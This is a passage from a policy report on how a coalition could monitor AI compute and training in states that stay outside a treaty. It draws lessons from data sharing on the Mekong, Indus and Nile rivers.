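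The two ends of ChinaTalk's range for smuggled chips differ by more than 1.1 million H100-equivalents, enough for eleven clusters of 100,000. The estimate helps in judging the size of China's AI industry, but it could not show that a particular secret cluster exists. Even an accurate total would not show where the chips are. Horinger and the VNET campus together have about 204,000 H100-equivalents, or 11% of the chips that ChinaTalk places inside China. Both use Huawei chips, so knowing about them does not help locate the smuggled Nvidia chips.

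Customs data are most useful when members can compare them with a declaration. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for chip imports that far exceed the needs of a region's declared data centres. But an outside state declares no data centres, and smugglers try to disguise their shipments or keep them out of the records.

Chips made inside the state never cross a border, and ChinaTalk estimates that they already provide half of the computing capacity located in China. Members would have to track what the factories import, such as chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. A shortage of this memory currently limits Huawei's production, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories produce more of it. If so, members will learn less about China's chip output from foreign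 suppliers' records. Satellite images can reveal a new chip factory but not how many working chips it produces.

If the United States stayed outside, supply-chain records could be more useful. Taiwanese factories make most of the advanced AI chips that American companies buy, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory. A coalition that obtained those suppliers' records could estimate American computing capacity quite well, although the records would not show which chips trained a model.

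### Insiders, defectors and money

People who work at a data centre may know what its chips are being used for. Wasil and colleagues also list contractors and local residents as possible sources. Baker and colleagues say informants could be useful even if a developer spread its work over many small clusters. Suppliers of generators, cooling equipment and other specialised parts may also have documents that reveal an unknown site.

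Anonymous sources have already provided early warning of at least one Chinese project. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* relays Bloomberg reports of a site of about one gigawatt in Ulanqab that could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. Bloomberg attributes this to people familiar with the plans, and DeepSeek has not confirmed it. Early reports of this kind can be wrong, but analysts can still use them to choose which area to photograph.

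Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for clusters of every size down to 16 H100s, partly because they assume that governments would sign such a treaty only if many people were already worried about AI. Fewer employees in a state that refuses to join may share that worry, and the state can punish those who talk. Members cannot protect an informant inside such a state, though they could offer money and asylum to someone who leaves. The history of the Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that defectors can be valuable but may come many years late.

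Members could also track payments for AI equipment. A 100 MW site costs about $3.8 billion, based on Epoch's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Banks in member states could report suspicious purchases, but buyers can use shell companies to hide their identities, and a government that uses domestic banks and suppliers could avoid these reports entirely.

Major intelligence services may know far more than any of these sources reveal. They might intercept communications or recruit someone inside a developer. But governments rarely publish such evidence, so a coalition that depends on it may have to trust the country that provides it.

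### Working backwards from released models

A published model is direct evidence that training took place. If a developer releases a model's parameters, anyone can count them, and the developer may report in a paper how much training data it used. Suppose a model uses 40 billion parameters for each token and its developer reports 15 trillion training tokens. The earlier formula then gives a training compute of 6 × 40 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

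The number of tokens is still self-reported. If the developer used 30 trillion, training took twice as much compute, but the released file would not show it. The formula also leaves out later reinforcement learning, which can use a lot of compute. Many developers publish neither number, and Scher and colleagues found confident compute estimates for only some of the notable models they examined. A model kept inside a company or an army provides no evidence.

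The method works better for a whole country. In a companion article, ChinaTalk estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, and again reached about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The two authors compared their work only after finishing, so the match is encouraging. But ChinaTalk is confident in the figure only to within an order of magnitude.

### What stays hidden?

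Members can sometimes tell from outside that a data centre is operating, but not what it is being used for. The methods described earlier for recognising training by its power use need detailed measurements from the site or its power supply, which a monthly total from the grid would not provide. For the VNET campus, the best public evidence of training is the company's own statement that it handles "training related requests", so members would be relying on self-reported data even though the state has no duty to give them any.

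Who uses the chips may be equally uncertain. Epoch AI lists ByteDance as the owner and user of the VNET chips, but marks both entries as speculative. American developers also rent chips from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, often under secret arrangements.

When developers rent compute abroad, linking a site to a developer is even harder. More than a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate is outside China, much of it in South-East Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers could use this capacity for large training runs, citing network delays, but this seems too reassuring because a developer can copy its data to a foreign cluster and run the whole training there. Members can require cloud companies on their territory to report such runs, so they may learn about an outside developer's training more easily when it takes place on their territory than when it takes place in the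 developer's home country.

Small sites are the hardest to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 1,000 H100s draw about 1 MW and that their power use has no distinctive pattern visible from outside. A large hotel, hospital or cold-storage warehouse can draw a similar amount. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW worldwide, which does not include these other buildings.

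At 40% utilisation, a site with 1,000 H100s would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. A 10 MW site with 7,000 could do it in about 41 days, yet it is only a tenth of the size at which Epoch AI says its coverage weakens. The same source cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which probably misses many Chinese sites. Ten 10 MW sites could together match the 100 MW example if their owner could link them for one training run. Private high-speed links between nearby sites would make that easier than the ordinary internet connections described earlier.

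### Would members find out in time?

Members who checked satellite images every month could often notice a new site long before its first chip was switched on. Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building was operating by June 2025, 20 months later. The VNET campus took about 15 months from land clearing to the estimated start of operations.

Members have much less time to detect a training run. The 100 MW site could pass 10²⁵ FLOP in four days, and photographs taken before and after might look the same. When Epoch AI updated its page on the VNET campus on 30 October 2026, the latest high-resolution image was from 6 May. In those 177 days, the campus's estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents could have performed about 7.5 × 10²⁶ operations. More frequent images would show new buildings sooner but would not reveal training runs.

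Members might have no construction to watch if the state put chips in an existing industrial building, such as an aluminium smelter, which already has a large power supply. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could visit every smelter to check for hidden data centres, but this would not work in a state that refused them entry.

The draft treaty's timetable for registering clusters also depends on access to them. Authorities would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The last two deadlines fall just before clusters of 1,000 and 100 could reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. But authorities would meet the deadlines by collecting mandatory reports and entering buildings, which an outside government would not do on the coalition's behalf.

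The case for basing rules on clusters instead of training runs is therefore even stronger for outside states. Members could agree in advance how to respond when an outside state starts building a site above a certain size. They would normally need an insider, stolen records or the finished model to show that the state had carried out a particular training run.

### Who could do this for a smaller coalition?

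The draft treaty would rely mainly on its members for intelligence, including about states that refused to sign. That makes sense for a treaty led by the United States and China, which both have large intelligence services. A coalition of middle powers would have to pool resources or depend on one of the superpowers. American intelligence might help it monitor China, but the US government would have little reason to help it monitor the United States.

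Commercial images would be affordable for such a coalition. Weekly photographs of 100 known sites, each covering five square kilometres, would cost about $400,000 a year at $15 per square kilometre and about $8 million at $300, not counting analysts' salaries. Private groups could also do the work. Wasil and colleagues mention that one such group, the Open Nuclear Network, used commercial images to reveal new tunnelling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. Members could fund several independent teams and publish the teams' methods, which would make it harder for an outside state to dismiss the findings as one rival's accusation.

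*AI needs trust*, a September 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, proposes that Australia develop verification technology. Australia has no frontier AI developers that it would want to protect or that could benefit from a rival's secrets. It also has experience with the treaty banning nuclear tests, hosting 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities, the third most of any country. Its safeguards office already researches verification for nuclear and chemical agreements, and its AI Safety Institute has A$29.9 million over four years, but neither body has a mandate to verify AI agreements.

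The proposal acknowledges that China would probably not see an American ally as neutral. Australia's existing stations would also be of little direct use, because they detect explosions and radioactive particles, which training doesn't produce. The institute's most concrete suggestion is to test power monitoring and other instruments in some of Australia's 160 data centres. This would help members check each other and any state that later agreed to admit inspectors. Australia could contribute more to monitoring states that stay outside by paying for satellite analysis and combining it with trade records from countries that supply chips and chipmaking equipment.

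## How has the Mekong River Commission worked without China as a member?

Over three decades, the Mekong River Commission has persuaded China to share more and more river data, but not to join. The Commission has no authority over Chinese dams, and in November 2026 Vietnam was still asking for better information about how upstream dams operate.

The Mekong rises in China, where it is called the Lancang, then passes Myanmar, Laos, Thailand, Cambodia and Vietnam. About 70 million people depend on it. Cambodia, Laos, Thailand and Vietnam founded the Mekong River Commission by treaty in April 1995. The treaty, reproduced in the Commission's *1995 Mekong Agreement and Procedures*, allows any other country on the river to join if the existing members consent. China and Myanmar have been dialogue partners since 1996, which means they attend meetings and take part in joint studies but have no duties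 under the treaty.

### What the members owe each other

Even the members have fairly light duties. When one of them plans to use water from the river, the treaty sets out how much say the others get:

| Where and when | Use within the Mekong basin | Diversion to another basin |
|---|---|---|
| Tributaries, all year | Notification | Notification |
| Main river, wet season | Notification | Prior consultation |
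| Main river, dry season | Prior consultation | Agreement of all four members |

Notification means sending the other three countries information about the project. In a prior consultation, the country must also give them enough data to study the likely effects, and all four then try to agree. Under the treaty, the others cannot veto the project, but the country must take their rights into account. Only a dry-season diversion out of the basin normally needs the consent of all four.

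A hydropower dam on the main river uses water in the dry season too, so it requires prior consultation. The first dam to go through this process was Xayaburi in northern Laos. Anoulak Kittikhoun, a former head of the Commission's secretariat, describes the dispute in the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Counterpoint Southeast Asia #16* (2025). Vietnam asked for a ten-year delay, and Laos built the dam anyway. But Laos also accepted many of the secretariat's proposed design changes, at an extra cost of half a billion dollars. A 1975 rule had let any country veto a project on the main river, which Kittikhoun says proved unworkable.

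In 2001 the members adopted rules on sharing data, which cover twelve subjects, from water resources to tourism. However, sharing is subject to each country's laws, particularly those on national security and commercial secrets. A government that classified its reservoir levels could probably withhold them without breaking the rules. The secretariat keeps the shared database and is responsible for the quality of the data, but the rules do not give it the right to inspect a dam or a measuring station.

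Members can check some of the reported data against readings taken downstream. Water that passes a station in Laos reaches Cambodia some days later, so if Laos reported a false level, the Cambodian readings would probably not match it. Thailand can check China's self-reported figures in much the same way against the members' own gauge at Chiang Saen, a short way downstream of China and Myanmar.

### What China shares and what it leaves out

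China began sharing data in 2002, providing daily rainfall and river readings from two stations during the wet season. In 2013 it added dry-season data during drought emergencies, according to *How two decades of data sharing enables water collaboration* (Pinsri, 2026). It began sharing data year-round in 2020, after the US government accused it of "hoarding" water behind 11 dams. China denied the accusation, but the criticism had intensified the push for more data, according to Reuters' *China commits to share year round water data with Mekong River Commission* (2020).

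These talks also took place outside the Commission. China proposed its own body, Lancang-Mekong Cooperation, in 2014, and the leaders of all six countries on the river launched it in 2016. FAOLEX, the legal database of the UN's food agency, lists the 2020 arrangement as a memorandum under that body, titled *Memorandum of Understanding under the Joint Working Group on Water Resources Cooperation*. Judging by its title, the memorandum covers data that China gives to the other five countries, with nothing in return.

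Nông nghiệp và Môi trường (2025) reports that, at a meeting with the Commission in 2025, China promised to keep sending data from its Jinghong and Man'an stations and said it would like data from some of the members' stations in return. The same year, the six countries agreed to supply each other with data, which Zhang and Yun (2026), in *Shared resource, shared future*, call a crucial shift away from one-sided provision by China. The agreement took a while to become official, and in August 2026 a commentary in KPL's *Shared Water of Lancang-Mekong River, Jointly Compose a New Chapter of Cooperation* (2026) still described it as agreed "in principle".

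Officials from all six countries finally signed the memorandum in Hanoi on 19 November 2026. According to VietnamPlus' *Mekong–Lancang Ministerial Meeting promotes water information sharing*, it covers 24 stations: seven in Cambodia, six each in Laos and Thailand, two each in China and Vietnam, and one in Myanmar. Sài Gòn Giải Phóng's *6 quốc gia Mekong* adds that the countries will share the readings in real time.

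This gives the Commission's members useful new information, but less than the number of stations suggests. China still provides data from two stations, as it did in 2002, and the four members already had a system for exchanging their own data. The members gain faster readings and data from a station in Myanmar, while China gains access to 22 stations outside its borders.

The biggest gap concerns the dams. If one ignores evaporation and other small losses, the water in a reservoir follows a simple rule:

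change in stored water = inflow − outflow

A station below a dam measures little more than the outflow. Suppose it shows 1,000 cubic metres per second. The river above the dam might be carrying the same amount because of a drought, or it might be carrying 2,000 while the operator keeps half. In the second case, the reservoir would gain about 2.6 billion cubic metres in 30 days. A country downstream could not tell from the reading which was happening, or how much water the operator could release later.

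Kittikhoun confirmed this gap while he was head of the secretariat. In Sixth Tone's *China, Mekong Countries One Step Closer to Real-Time Water Data Sharing* (2023), he said that information on reservoir operations "has not been shared yet" because governments had long regarded dams as a sovereign matter. In the South China Morning Post's *China, Mekong states boost data sharing to close ‘gap of uncertainty’*, he said the Commission wanted to know the inflow, storage level, outflow and general plan for the year at important dams such as Jinghong. He also wanted earlier warnings when operators had to depart from that plan.

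VietnamPlus' *Mekong-Lancang countries reach agreement on dam operation data sharing* (2023) reports that officials from all six countries accepted a recommendation to share storage levels and hydropower data in near real time at a joint meeting in Beijing in September 2023. But the memorandum they signed in Hanoi three years later was about river stations. At the Hanoi meeting, Vietnam asked the others for data on reservoir operations and for notice before dams release or hold back water. It raised the subject again at the Commission's own council the next day.

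Vietnam is unlikely to have made these requests if it already received such data regularly from China. Some of the requests may also have been meant for Laos, which has many dams. But the Commission's members do share some information on how their hydropower plants operate, and VietnamPlus' *Mekong River cooperation strengthened to safeguard regional water security* (2026) reports that they continued to do so in 2026.

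### Did Chinese dams cause the 2019 drought?

In 2019, parts of the lower Mekong fell to record lows. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, blamed a lack of rain and said China had suffered too. The commission's members could not properly check this because they had no figures for the Chinese reservoirs.

Basist and Williams (2020), in *Monitoring the Quantity of Water Flowing Through the Upper Mekong Basin*, tried to answer the question with satellite data. Basist runs Eyes on Earth, a small American company that analyses such data, and the US government paid for the study. Wet ground gives off less microwave radiation than dry ground at the same temperature, so they used measurements of this radiation to build an index of how wet the upper basin was. They then compared the index with daily river heights at Chiang Saen, using data from 1992 to 2019.

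From this they built a model of how high the river would have been without the dams. The effect of the dams is then the difference between two heights:

effect of dams = measured height − predicted natural height

A negative result in the wet season suggests that the dams are holding water back, and a positive result in the dry season suggests that they are releasing it. In 2019, the index showed that the upper basin was unusually wet during the monsoon, but the river at Chiang Saen stayed low. Basist and Williams concluded that the dams had held back the water. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, went further in *New evidence how China turned off the Mekong tap* and argued that nearly all of the upper basin's water had stayed behind the dams.

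The Commission's secretariat replied that the drought was largely due to low rainfall, a late and short monsoon, and El Niño, and that more evidence was needed to blame the dams for most of it. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing argued that the upper basin had also been dry and that the reservoirs relieved droughts by releasing water in the dry season.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the model. Some of the water in wet soil evaporates or sinks into the ground instead of reaching the river. The prediction also depends on a single gauge, and on how well the relationship between wetness and river height held up over nearly three decades. Eyes on Earth revised the model after consulting other experts. According to the Stimson Center's *Consultative processes lead to more accurate monitoring of the Mekong*, the new version still shows that the dams held back the flow between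 July and November 2019, but it also shows that dry-season releases roughly equal the amount held back in the wet season. The dams therefore seem to move water from one season to another, which makes "hoarding" a misleading word.

Images of the reservoirs support this explanation. The Stimson Center's *Discussing China's Dams on the Mekong* reports that operators sharply lowered the Xiaowan and Nuozhadu reservoirs in the first months of 2019, when flows at Chiang Saen were very high for the season. The operators then refilled both during the wet season and released very little water. They may just have been following their plan for generating electricity, but the timing was very bad for the countries downstream.

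The satellite findings don't prove that the dams caused the drought. China's part of the basin supplies only about a sixth of the Mekong's total annual flow, although it provides most of the water at Chiang Saen. An article reposted by Water Politics puts rainfall in the lower basin from January to October 2019 at 25% below the previous year's. Even Cambodianess' *More Transparency and Cooperation Needed for the Mekong River to Survive*, which accepts the satellite findings, attributes the drought in the lower basin mainly to the climate. Most likely, poor rains caused the drought and the refilling of the reservoirs made it worse along the main river. Chinese records of inflow and storage could show how much the refilling contributed.

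### Measuring a reservoir from space

The Stimson Center and Eyes on Earth launched the Mekong Dam Monitor in December 2020, again with American funding. It publishes regular estimates of river flow, surface wetness and the water levels behind dams, including those in China.

To estimate a reservoir's level, analysts first trace the edge of the water in a satellite image. Radar images work even through the clouds of the rainy season. They then lay this outline over a map of the valley's terrain from before the dam flooded it, such as the one that a NASA space shuttle made by radar in 2000. If the shoreline follows the 600-metre contour, the water is 600 metres above sea level. Comparing two dates gives the change in volume:

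change in volume ≈ average surface area × change in level

If a reservoir falls by 10 metres in 30 days while its surface shrinks from 200 to 180 square kilometres, it has lost about 1.9 billion cubic metres of water. The operator therefore released an average of about 730 cubic metres per second more than flowed in.

The shape of the valley limits how precisely satellite images can measure a reservoir's water level. Free images show details down to about 10 metres. Misplacing the shoreline by that distance changes the estimated level by one metre on a bank that rises one metre for every ten, but by 10 metres on a 45-degree slope. Analysts can reduce the error by using the whole shoreline, but narrow gorges remain difficult, and clouds or a long gap between images can hide short releases. Kittikhoun welcomed satellite monitoring with reservations, because it provides only estimates and cannot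 show what an operator plans to do next week.

### What changed after the Monitor appeared?

The Monitor had an early success. In the first days of January 2021, its analysts reported a sudden drop in the river below the Jinghong dam. On 5 January, China notified the Commission that it was cutting the dam's outflow by nearly half until 24 January because of work on power lines. The notice was helpful, but it came after the water had started to fall.

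The Monitor cannot explain China's decision to share data year-round, because China made it a few weeks before the launch. The Eyes on Earth study, which came out that April and led to much criticism, might have contributed. But the drought had also made the lack of dry-season data much harder to defend, and the Commission had been asking for more data for years.

By 2023, China was willing to discuss dam operations, a subject that Kittikhoun said had been a "no-go zone" three or four years earlier. He credits joint studies and patient work by the secretariat. Wang Zhijian, an expert on international rivers who spoke to Sixth Tone, suggests China has another motive, since providing data gives it "discourse power." That is plausible, because if outsiders publish weekly estimates of Chinese reservoirs and China releases no data, the public has only the outsiders' estimates.

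Evidence that China changed how it runs its dams is weaker. The commentary published by KPL says that during Typhoon Yagi in 2024, Chinese operators kept the outflow below the inflow to reduce flooding in Thailand and Laos. Its author is sympathetic to Lancang-Mekong Cooperation and gives no reservoir figures. Kittikhoun also credits the secretariat's work with helping to secure Chinese water releases during droughts. If these accounts are right, the benefits were real, but in each case China decided when to help and by how much.

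### A useful forum with little power

Kittikhoun considers the Commission a success. It cannot force anyone to act, but he argues that it calmed several disputes over dams, improved some of their designs and gave people along the river information they would otherwise lack. Pinsri reports that three of six panellists at a discussion in Bangkok in March 2026 also valued data sharing, naming it as the main achievement of Lancang-Mekong Cooperation. One of the six was Busadee Santipitaks, the Commission's current head, so the two bodies are not simply rivals.

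Critics such as Lee and Shin (2025), in *The Emergence of the Lancang Mekong Cooperation and its Impacts*, describe China's data sharing and emergency releases as "dressing up domination as cooperation". The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) cites research institutes that consider the Commission technically strong but politically weak. It adds that Vietnam's appeals in Hanoi could not change any dam's schedule, and that money from the Chinese-led Lancang-Mekong Cooperation has diluted the Commission's influence. The Commission wants to pay for its core work without foreign donors by 2030, which will be hard if its members don't contribute more.

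The Commission has collected information well but controlled dams poorly, so both sides are largely right. But the critics may overestimate how much China's absence explains the failure to control dams. Laos was a full member when it built the Xayaburi dam over Vietnam's objections. If China joined under the present treaty, it would have to consult the other members about new dams on the main river and help maintain minimum flows. It could still build the dams and cite national security to withhold some reservoir data. The treaty exempted projects that existed when the founders signed it, and China would surely insist on the same exemption for its existing dams.

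### How far does the comparison with AI go?

Kittikhoun recommends the Mekong model to other contested rivers, such as the Nile and the Amazon, and does not discuss AI. Applying it to AI training is therefore an analogy, and some parts fit much better than others:

| | Mekong | AI training in an outside state |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement on members' own territory | River gauges just below the border | No gauge; some records of chip sales and rented computing |
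| What satellites can measure | The level of a reservoir, and so the water stored in it | The size and likely power of a data centre, but not its use |
| Where the effects appear | Downstream, within days or weeks | Possibly anywhere, often only after the model's release |
| Basis for comparison | Decades of rainfall and river data | A few years of data on a fast-growing industry |
| What the outside state may want | Data from downstream stations | Perhaps incident reports or testing methods |
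| Who depends on whom | Members depend on water from China | Outside states may depend on chips or machines from members |

The most important difference between the Mekong and AI training is that China's neighbours can measure the river themselves. The gauge at Chiang Saen gives them a reading every day, whether or not China cooperates. A training run has no comparable physical effect across a border, so members of an AI agreement would have no measurements of their own to check against an outside state's figures. The closest equivalent would be records from a cloud company in a member state, which cover only the training that foreign developers do on that company's chips.

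Satellites are also better suited to monitoring dams than data centres. The dispute over the Mekong is largely about how much water the reservoirs hold, and the water's surface is visible from above. A satellite photograph of a data centre shows the site's capacity but not what the chips inside are doing.

China took 18 years to extend its data sharing from the wet season to the whole year, and the number of stations stayed the same. A training run can cross a compute threshold in days, so diplomacy this slow would help mainly with things that change slowly, such as the location of large data centres, their power supply and plans to expand them.

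China is upstream on the Mekong and can harm its neighbours far more than they can harm China. An AI coalition could more easily make outsiders depend on its members. If it included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which supply machines and parts that chipmakers need, it would have more to bargain with than the Commission ever had.

An AI agreement could copy dialogue-partner status almost directly. For example, the network of government institutes that test AI models could invite China to its technical meetings and exchange a short, fixed list of data with it, without asking it to accept any other duties. The members should offer some data from the start. China sent its own readings for more than twenty years before it asked for readings from downstream stations, and another outside state may not wait that long.

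The members should also decide early which data they need most, because an outside state will probably offer the least sensitive data first. China started with rainfall and river levels on the Mekong. An outside state in an AI agreement might start with descriptions of safety tests or reports of incidents, while data on the compute used in large training runs would correspond to data on how the dams are operated. Independent estimates may add some pressure to share more, but they don't guarantee it. Outsiders have published estimates of China's reservoir levels since 2020, and six years later Vietnam was still asking for the operators' own figures.

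## Does a binding duty to share data solve the problem?

A binding duty to share data helps while the governments involved want the agreement to work, but it may not survive a political crisis. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 requires India and Pakistan to exchange river data every month, and it stayed in force through several wars. India suspended it in April 2025. An arbitral court has since ruled that India had no right to do so, but India does not recognise the court and had not changed its position by October 2026.

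### What India and Pakistan owe each other

The treaty gives India the water of three eastern rivers and Pakistan most of the water of three western ones, the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab. The western rivers flow through territory that India controls before they reach Pakistan, and India may build hydropower plants on them within limits. Pakistan therefore wants to know what happens at India's dams and canals, much as Vietnam wants to know what happens at dams further up the Mekong.

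Article VI of the Indus Waters Treaty requires each country to supply the daily flow at every observation site and the daily withdrawals at the head of every canal, and either country can ask for more data, as Hasan, Salar and colleagues (2023) explain in *When the law is unclear*. The countries send these figures in monthly batches, up to three months after the measurements, according to India's Ministry of Water Resources' *Brief Provisions of Indus Waters Treaty 1960*. Each country also appoints a commissioner, and the two form the Permanent Indus Commission, which has held at least 110 meetings and 117 tours.

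Monthly tables arrive too late to warn of floods. Another clause, which Dawn (2025) quotes, requires each side to pass on what it knows about unusual releases and floods "as far in advance as practicable". India also used to send regular flood data from 1 July to 10 October, but the ministry calls this a gesture of goodwill that India reviewed every year. So even when the treaty worked, India shared some of the most urgent data voluntarily.

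India and Pakistan fought wars in 1965, 1971 and 1999 without ending the treaty. Until 2025, this record was probably the best argument that precise duties and a standing commission can survive political hostility.

### What stopped in April 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day, India placed the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably" gave up its support for cross-border terrorism, as Business Standard's *The river in between* (2026) recounts.

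India still shared some information with Pakistan. On 24 August, it warned Pakistan of a high flood in the Tawi, a tributary of the Chenab. An official source said in The Wire's *India Alerts Pakistan of Flood Threat on Chenab Tributary* that the warning went through the Indian High Commission because the treaty was in abeyance. Another Indian official said the warning was humanitarian and not given under the treaty, according to The Daily Ittefaq (2025). India sent two warnings about the Sutlej the next day. In The News' *India issues Sutlej flood alert to Pakistan*, Pakistan's commissioner confirmed the alerts but said the treaty's data exchange had not resumed.

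Pakistan still has its own gauges. Its commissioner detected "unusual, abrupt variations" in the Chenab between 7 and 15 December 2025, DW reported. By 19 December, readings at Marala, in Pakistan, were back within the range of the previous ten years, according to irrigation data in The Express Tribune. As on the Mekong, the readings could not show why the flow had changed or what an upstream operator would do next. By July 2026 the commissioner had written to his Indian counterpart four times about such fluctuations, according to *Escalating Indo-Pakistan water dispute* (Peoples' Review, 2026).

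| Information | Pakistan's earlier source | Since the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Daily flows and withdrawals in India | Monthly tables under the treaty | Not resumed by August 2025; India still held the treaty in abeyance in October 2026 |
| Flood warnings | A treaty duty, plus seasonal data as goodwill | Some sent through diplomats in August 2025 |
| Construction schedule of India's Ratle dam | Voluntary updates from India | Stopped; a court has ordered notice of changes, but India rejects the order |
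| Flow of the Chenab at Marala | Pakistan's own gauge | Continues |

India probably kept sending the flood warnings because it gave up little by doing so and they could save lives. It could also send them without appearing to comply with the treaty, which would have been harder with the monthly tables.

### The court that India does not recognise

The court case began before the suspension. Pakistan had objected to the design of two Indian hydropower projects, Kishenganga and Ratle. Under the treaty, certain technical questions go to a neutral expert and other disputes go to a Court of Arbitration. In 2022 the World Bank, which has a role in appointing both, let both procedures go ahead at the same time. India accepts the expert but argues that the treaty does not allow parallel proceedings on the same issues, as The Wire's *India Rejects Hague Court of Arbitration's Indus Waters Treaty Award*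 explains. The court rejected India's argument in July 2023.

After the suspension, the court ruled in June 2025 that it could continue with the case. In August 2025 it found that India must generally let the western rivers flow and that exceptions for hydropower are narrow. Early in 2026 it ordered India to produce operating logbooks and design data, but India refused, according to *Indus Waters Treaty in abeyance* (2026), an article in the partisan Indian weekly Organiser. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing* (2026) notes that India also stayed away from the April hearing on whether the treaty was still in force.

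The court decided that question unanimously on 31 August 2026. ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) sets out the reasoning:

- The treaty does not let one party suspend or end it alone, and a state's sovereignty does not give it that right either.
- Pakistan had not broken the treaty by objecting to dams or by declining to renegotiate. Support for terrorism, even if India's allegation were true, would not breach a treaty about the use of water.
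- Population growth, energy needs, climate change and better dam technology did not meet the strict conditions for ending a treaty because circumstances had changed. The court considered such changes foreseeable, not central to the original consent, or too small to transform India's duties.
- The suspension was not a lawful countermeasure, meaning a normally unlawful step that a state takes to make another state stop its own violation. Among other problems, it disabled the treaty's procedure for settling disputes.

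The court also told India not to pour concrete for key parts of the Ratle dam until 90 days after the neutral expert's decision, which is expected in July 2027. India rejected the award the same day and repeated that the treaty remained in abeyance. Naho Mirumachi, a professor at King's College London, told Business Standard that the ruling carries diplomatic weight. That may help Pakistan find mediators, but the ruling does not provide the missing tables.

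A state leaving an AI agreement would probably argue that the technology had changed radically since it signed. The Indus ruling suggests that a court might not accept this, because anyone signing such an agreement would expect rapid progress. But a judgment against that state would be of limited use to members who needed the figures for a training run that had already ended.

### When the outsiders are downstream

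Members of the Mekong agreement want data from an upstream state that hasn't joined, whereas the main states outside the Nile's Cooperative Framework Agreement are downstream. The Nile agreement entered into force in October 2024 without Egypt and Sudan, although both depend heavily on water from Ethiopia, which is a member.

Egypt and Sudan stayed out partly to protect an older claim. In 1959 they divided the Nile's estimated annual flow of 84 billion cubic metres between themselves, with 55.5 billion for Egypt, 18.5 billion for Sudan and the remaining 10 billion counted as evaporation. Ethiopia, the source of more than 86% of the water, got no share, and neither did the other countries where the water originates. *Assessing International Transboundary Water Management Practices to Extract Contextual Lessons* (Deribe, Melesse and colleagues, 2024) recounts how negotiators of the new agreement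 could not settle Article 14b. Upstream states offered not to significantly affect another state's water security. Egypt and Sudan wanted the text to protect their "current uses and rights" as well, which would have supported the 1959 shares.

The agreement requires its members to exchange data, but Ethiopia owes Egypt and Sudan nothing under it. The two countries have tried to get information about the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam on the Blue Nile in other ways. The dam's reservoir can hold about 74 billion cubic metres, roughly one and a half times the Blue Nile's average annual flow. Filling it evenly over five years would hold back about 15 billion cubic metres a year, or 30% of that flow. Downstream operators therefore needed to know the filling schedule, especially in case of a drought.

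The three countries signed a declaration of principles in 2015 that called for joint studies, the data needed for them, and guidelines on filling the reservoir, but they never agreed on the guidelines. In July 2020, Sudan's gauge near the border showed the flow falling by 90 million cubic metres a day, while Ethiopian officials gave conflicting accounts of whether filling had begun. As on the Chenab, the downstream state could detect the change without help but could not plan for it.

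In April 2021, before the second filling of the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam, Ethiopia invited Egypt and Sudan to name dam operators who would exchange data with its own. Both refused because they wanted data exchange to be part of a binding agreement on filling and operation. Accepting the data alone could have looked like consent to the filling. Ethiopia opened the dam in September 2025 without such an agreement. When floods hit Sudan soon afterwards, Egypt blamed uncoordinated releases from the dam, which Ethiopia denied.

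When the outside state is the one at risk, the members lose little information by its absence, but the agreement does not reassure that state. A US–China agreement on training would put most other countries in this position. They might suffer if a dangerous model escaped control, yet they would have no right to see the declarations. A member could choose to give them some figures, but the 2021 offer suggests that a worried state may refuse data that come without any limit on the activity itself.

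The comparison has limits because water flows in only one direction. India has much less use for Pakistan's readings than Pakistan has for India's, because most of the water measured in Pakistan has already left India. Training in either the United States or China could harm the other, so each would have a reason to want the other's data. An AI agreement between the two leading states could therefore rest on a more equal exchange, though if one side stopped reporting, the other would probably stop too.

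### The general duty to exchange water data

The UN Watercourses Convention, which the General Assembly adopted in 1997 and which took effect in 2014, also sets a general rule that states must regularly exchange "readily available" data on a shared river. If another state asks for data that are not readily available, a government must use its best efforts to provide them. Where appropriate, it must also process data into a usable form. A state planning a project that could seriously affect its neighbours must notify them and supply the technical data. However, the convention does not oblige states to share data vital to their national defence or security.

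Many of the states that matter most have not joined the convention. China and Turkey, both upstream on major rivers, were two of the three states that voted against it. India and Pakistan abstained, although Hasan and colleagues note that neither specifically objected to sharing data. Deribe and colleagues list all the Nile basin countries, India, Pakistan, China and the United States among those that had not ratified the convention by 2024. Lawyers often treat its main principles as customary law, which binds even states that have not signed. Turkey says it is not bound, and a state that has objected from the start may have legal grounds for saying so.

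Formal arrangements are also uncommon. Of 153 countries that share rivers, lakes or aquifers, only 24 reported having an operational arrangement for cooperation over them in 2021, according to a UN figure that Deribe and colleagues cite. Even countries with an arrangement may not share data. *Data exchange protocols in shared waters*, an article on a Springer Nature research site, says that protocols (written rules on which data to share and how often) are increasingly common, but describes the current level of exchange as "frustratingly low" in depth and scope.

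The article suggests that drafters often start from legal principles without asking who needs the data and for what. A flood-prone basin needs frequent readings of river levels, while one with polluting industries needs measurements of water quality. If a protocol demands every kind of data, officials may have little reason to collect much of it, and poorer countries may be unable to. The article recommends starting with a small core of data and adding more later.

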